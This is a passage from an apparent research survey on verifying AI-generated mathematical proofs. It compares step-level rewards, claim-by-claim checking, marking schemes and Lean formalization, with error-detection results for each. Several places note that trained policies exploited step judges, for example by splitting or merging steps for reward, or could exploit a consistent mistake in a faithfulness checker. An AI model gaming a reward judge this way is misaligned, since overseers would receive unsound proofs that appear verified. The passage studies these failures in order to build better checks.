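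Other experiments with step rewards had mixed results. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that policies quickly exploited a step judge trained on correct labels, but exploited one trained without labels less often and less severely. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried several kinds of step reward, including verdicts from a model, and found that none helped at any of three model sizes. None of these experiments measured whether training produced sounder proofs.

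### Checking a proof claim by claim

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues had a model rewrite a proof before judging it. The rewritten proof consists of modules in ordinary language, each with its premises, its conclusion and a proof of that conclusion. It also records which modules depend on which others, and no chain of dependencies may lead back to its start. The earlier derivation that divides by x − y might become two modules:

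- **Claim.** If x² − 6x = y² − 6y and x ≠ y, then x + y = 6. Proof: factorise and divide by x − y.
- **Theorem.** If x² − 6x = y² − 6y and x + 2y = 12, then x = 0 and y = 6. Proof: apply the claim and subtract.

A judge then checks each module separately, assuming that any other modules it relies on are correct. The proof of the claim is valid, but the proof of the theorem is not, because it never shows that x ≠ y, which the claim requires. The original proof left this assumption unstated, and the rewriting makes it an explicit premise that the judge can check.

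A poor translation can also hide the error. If the model adds the missing case x = y while rewriting, the judge will accept a proof that the policy never wrote. To reduce this risk, the model can compare its version with the original and correct any differences. Another model call then decides which of the reported faults are serious enough to count. The whole process can run several times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it.

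Barkallah and colleagues compared this method with a judge that reads the whole proof, using the same model for both:

| Test material | Result |
|---|---|
| 200 competition proofs | Both found about 90% of wrong steps in eight runs; the new method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof |
| 100 research papers with 109 errors that their authors later disclosed | The new method found more errors with fewer false alarms, but both still missed roughly 40% in eight runs |
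| 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, with 24 errors found by referees | In one run, the new method found 66% of errors and the ordinary judge 54%, with precision of 77% and 76% |

The last test is the most demanding, because a method had to explain the error as well as locate it, but the difference is only about three errors. A single run of the new method also uses many more model calls. Giving the ordinary judge more computation probably wouldn't have closed the gap, since further runs barely increased the number of errors it found. Some of the benefit comes from the rewriting itself, because on the competition proofs, judging the rewritten version in one go also beat the ordinary judge.

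Barkallah and colleagues did not use the method as a reward. They suggest training models to write proofs in this format directly, which would remove the need for translation. But the policy would then choose where to divide its proofs, and the policies in ScalePRM learned to exploit that choice.

### What each method can miss

| Method | Error inside a step | Wrong split into steps | Fault that no check raises | False premise shared by prover and judge |
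|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with a check on its objections | Easy to overlook in a long proof | Not applicable | Passes, as there is no objection to review | Passes |
| Marking scheme | May pass if the scheme doesn't mention it | Not applicable | Passes | Fails if the scheme contradicts it |
| Step-level reward | Easier to locate | The policy can split or merge steps to gain reward | Passes | Passes |
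| Claim-by-claim checking | Easier to spot in a short module | Translation may hide or add a fault | Passes | Stated openly, but passes if the judge believes it |

A shared false premise is the hardest of these to catch by adding more checks with the same model. For the research problems, Barkallah and colleagues told the judge to look up cited definitions on the web and verify that the proof used each cited result correctly. The web lookups can correct a shared mistake because they bring in outside information.

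Kong and colleagues' data suggest that unsupported premises are not the most common problem. Of the 112 wrong proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, they attributed 74 to faulty reasoning, 25 to an incomplete or badly connected argument and only one to an unsupported premise or misapplied theorem. When GPT-5.5 wrote proofs itself, such premises caused 13% of its failures. But the 112 proofs came from various models, so they provide little evidence about a prover that shares its judge's false beliefs.

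### What translation into Lean settles

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by its rules. For example, a proof that cancels the factor x − y has to show that x − y isn't zero. The derivation with x + 2y = 9 would fail at that step even though its final answer is right. A policy that writes its proofs in Lean can also receive reliable rewards for parts of a proof. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) combines a reward for the whole proof with rewards based on Lean's check of each tactic (a single command in the proof).

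If the policy writes in ordinary language, a model has to translate the proof into Lean before Lean can check it. If Lean accepts the translation, the formal statement is a theorem, but the original proof may still be wrong because the translator may have filled its gaps. If Lean rejects the translation, the translator may have introduced the error. Checking the translation step by step, as with the logic puzzles, makes both problems less likely, but whether the translation matches the original remains partly a matter of judgment.

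The formal statement may also differ from the intended one. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. Mathematicians usually take for granted that the set isn't empty, but a formal version has to include that condition. Without it, the statement is false, so Lean would reject every attempted proof and a policy would get no reward for a sound argument. An extra condition is more dangerous. If a translator added x ≠ y to the earlier problem, "(0, 6) is the only solution" would become true, and Lean would accept the proof that omits (4, 4). In a pilot study, 19% of one model's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning.

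*FaithSieve* (2026) uses a language model to check for such changes before relying on Lean's result. The model scores how well each formal statement matches a step of the original proof. A high average score isn't enough if the statement proves the converse, assumes what it should prove or changes the conclusion. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) likewise separates whether a formal statement has the right meaning from whether it is true, and matches the formal and original versions passage by passage. These checks again leave part of the decision to a model, although comparing two statements is a smaller task than judging a whole proof. A policy could still exploit a consistent mistake in the comparison.

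If people check the formal statements in advance and the policy writes its proofs in Lean, the reward comes from an external verifier again. This is practical only where Lean's libraries contain the necessary definitions and theorems, and they still lack much of modern research mathematics. Barkallah and colleagues note that formalising a research result can take experts months or years, even with substantial help from AI.
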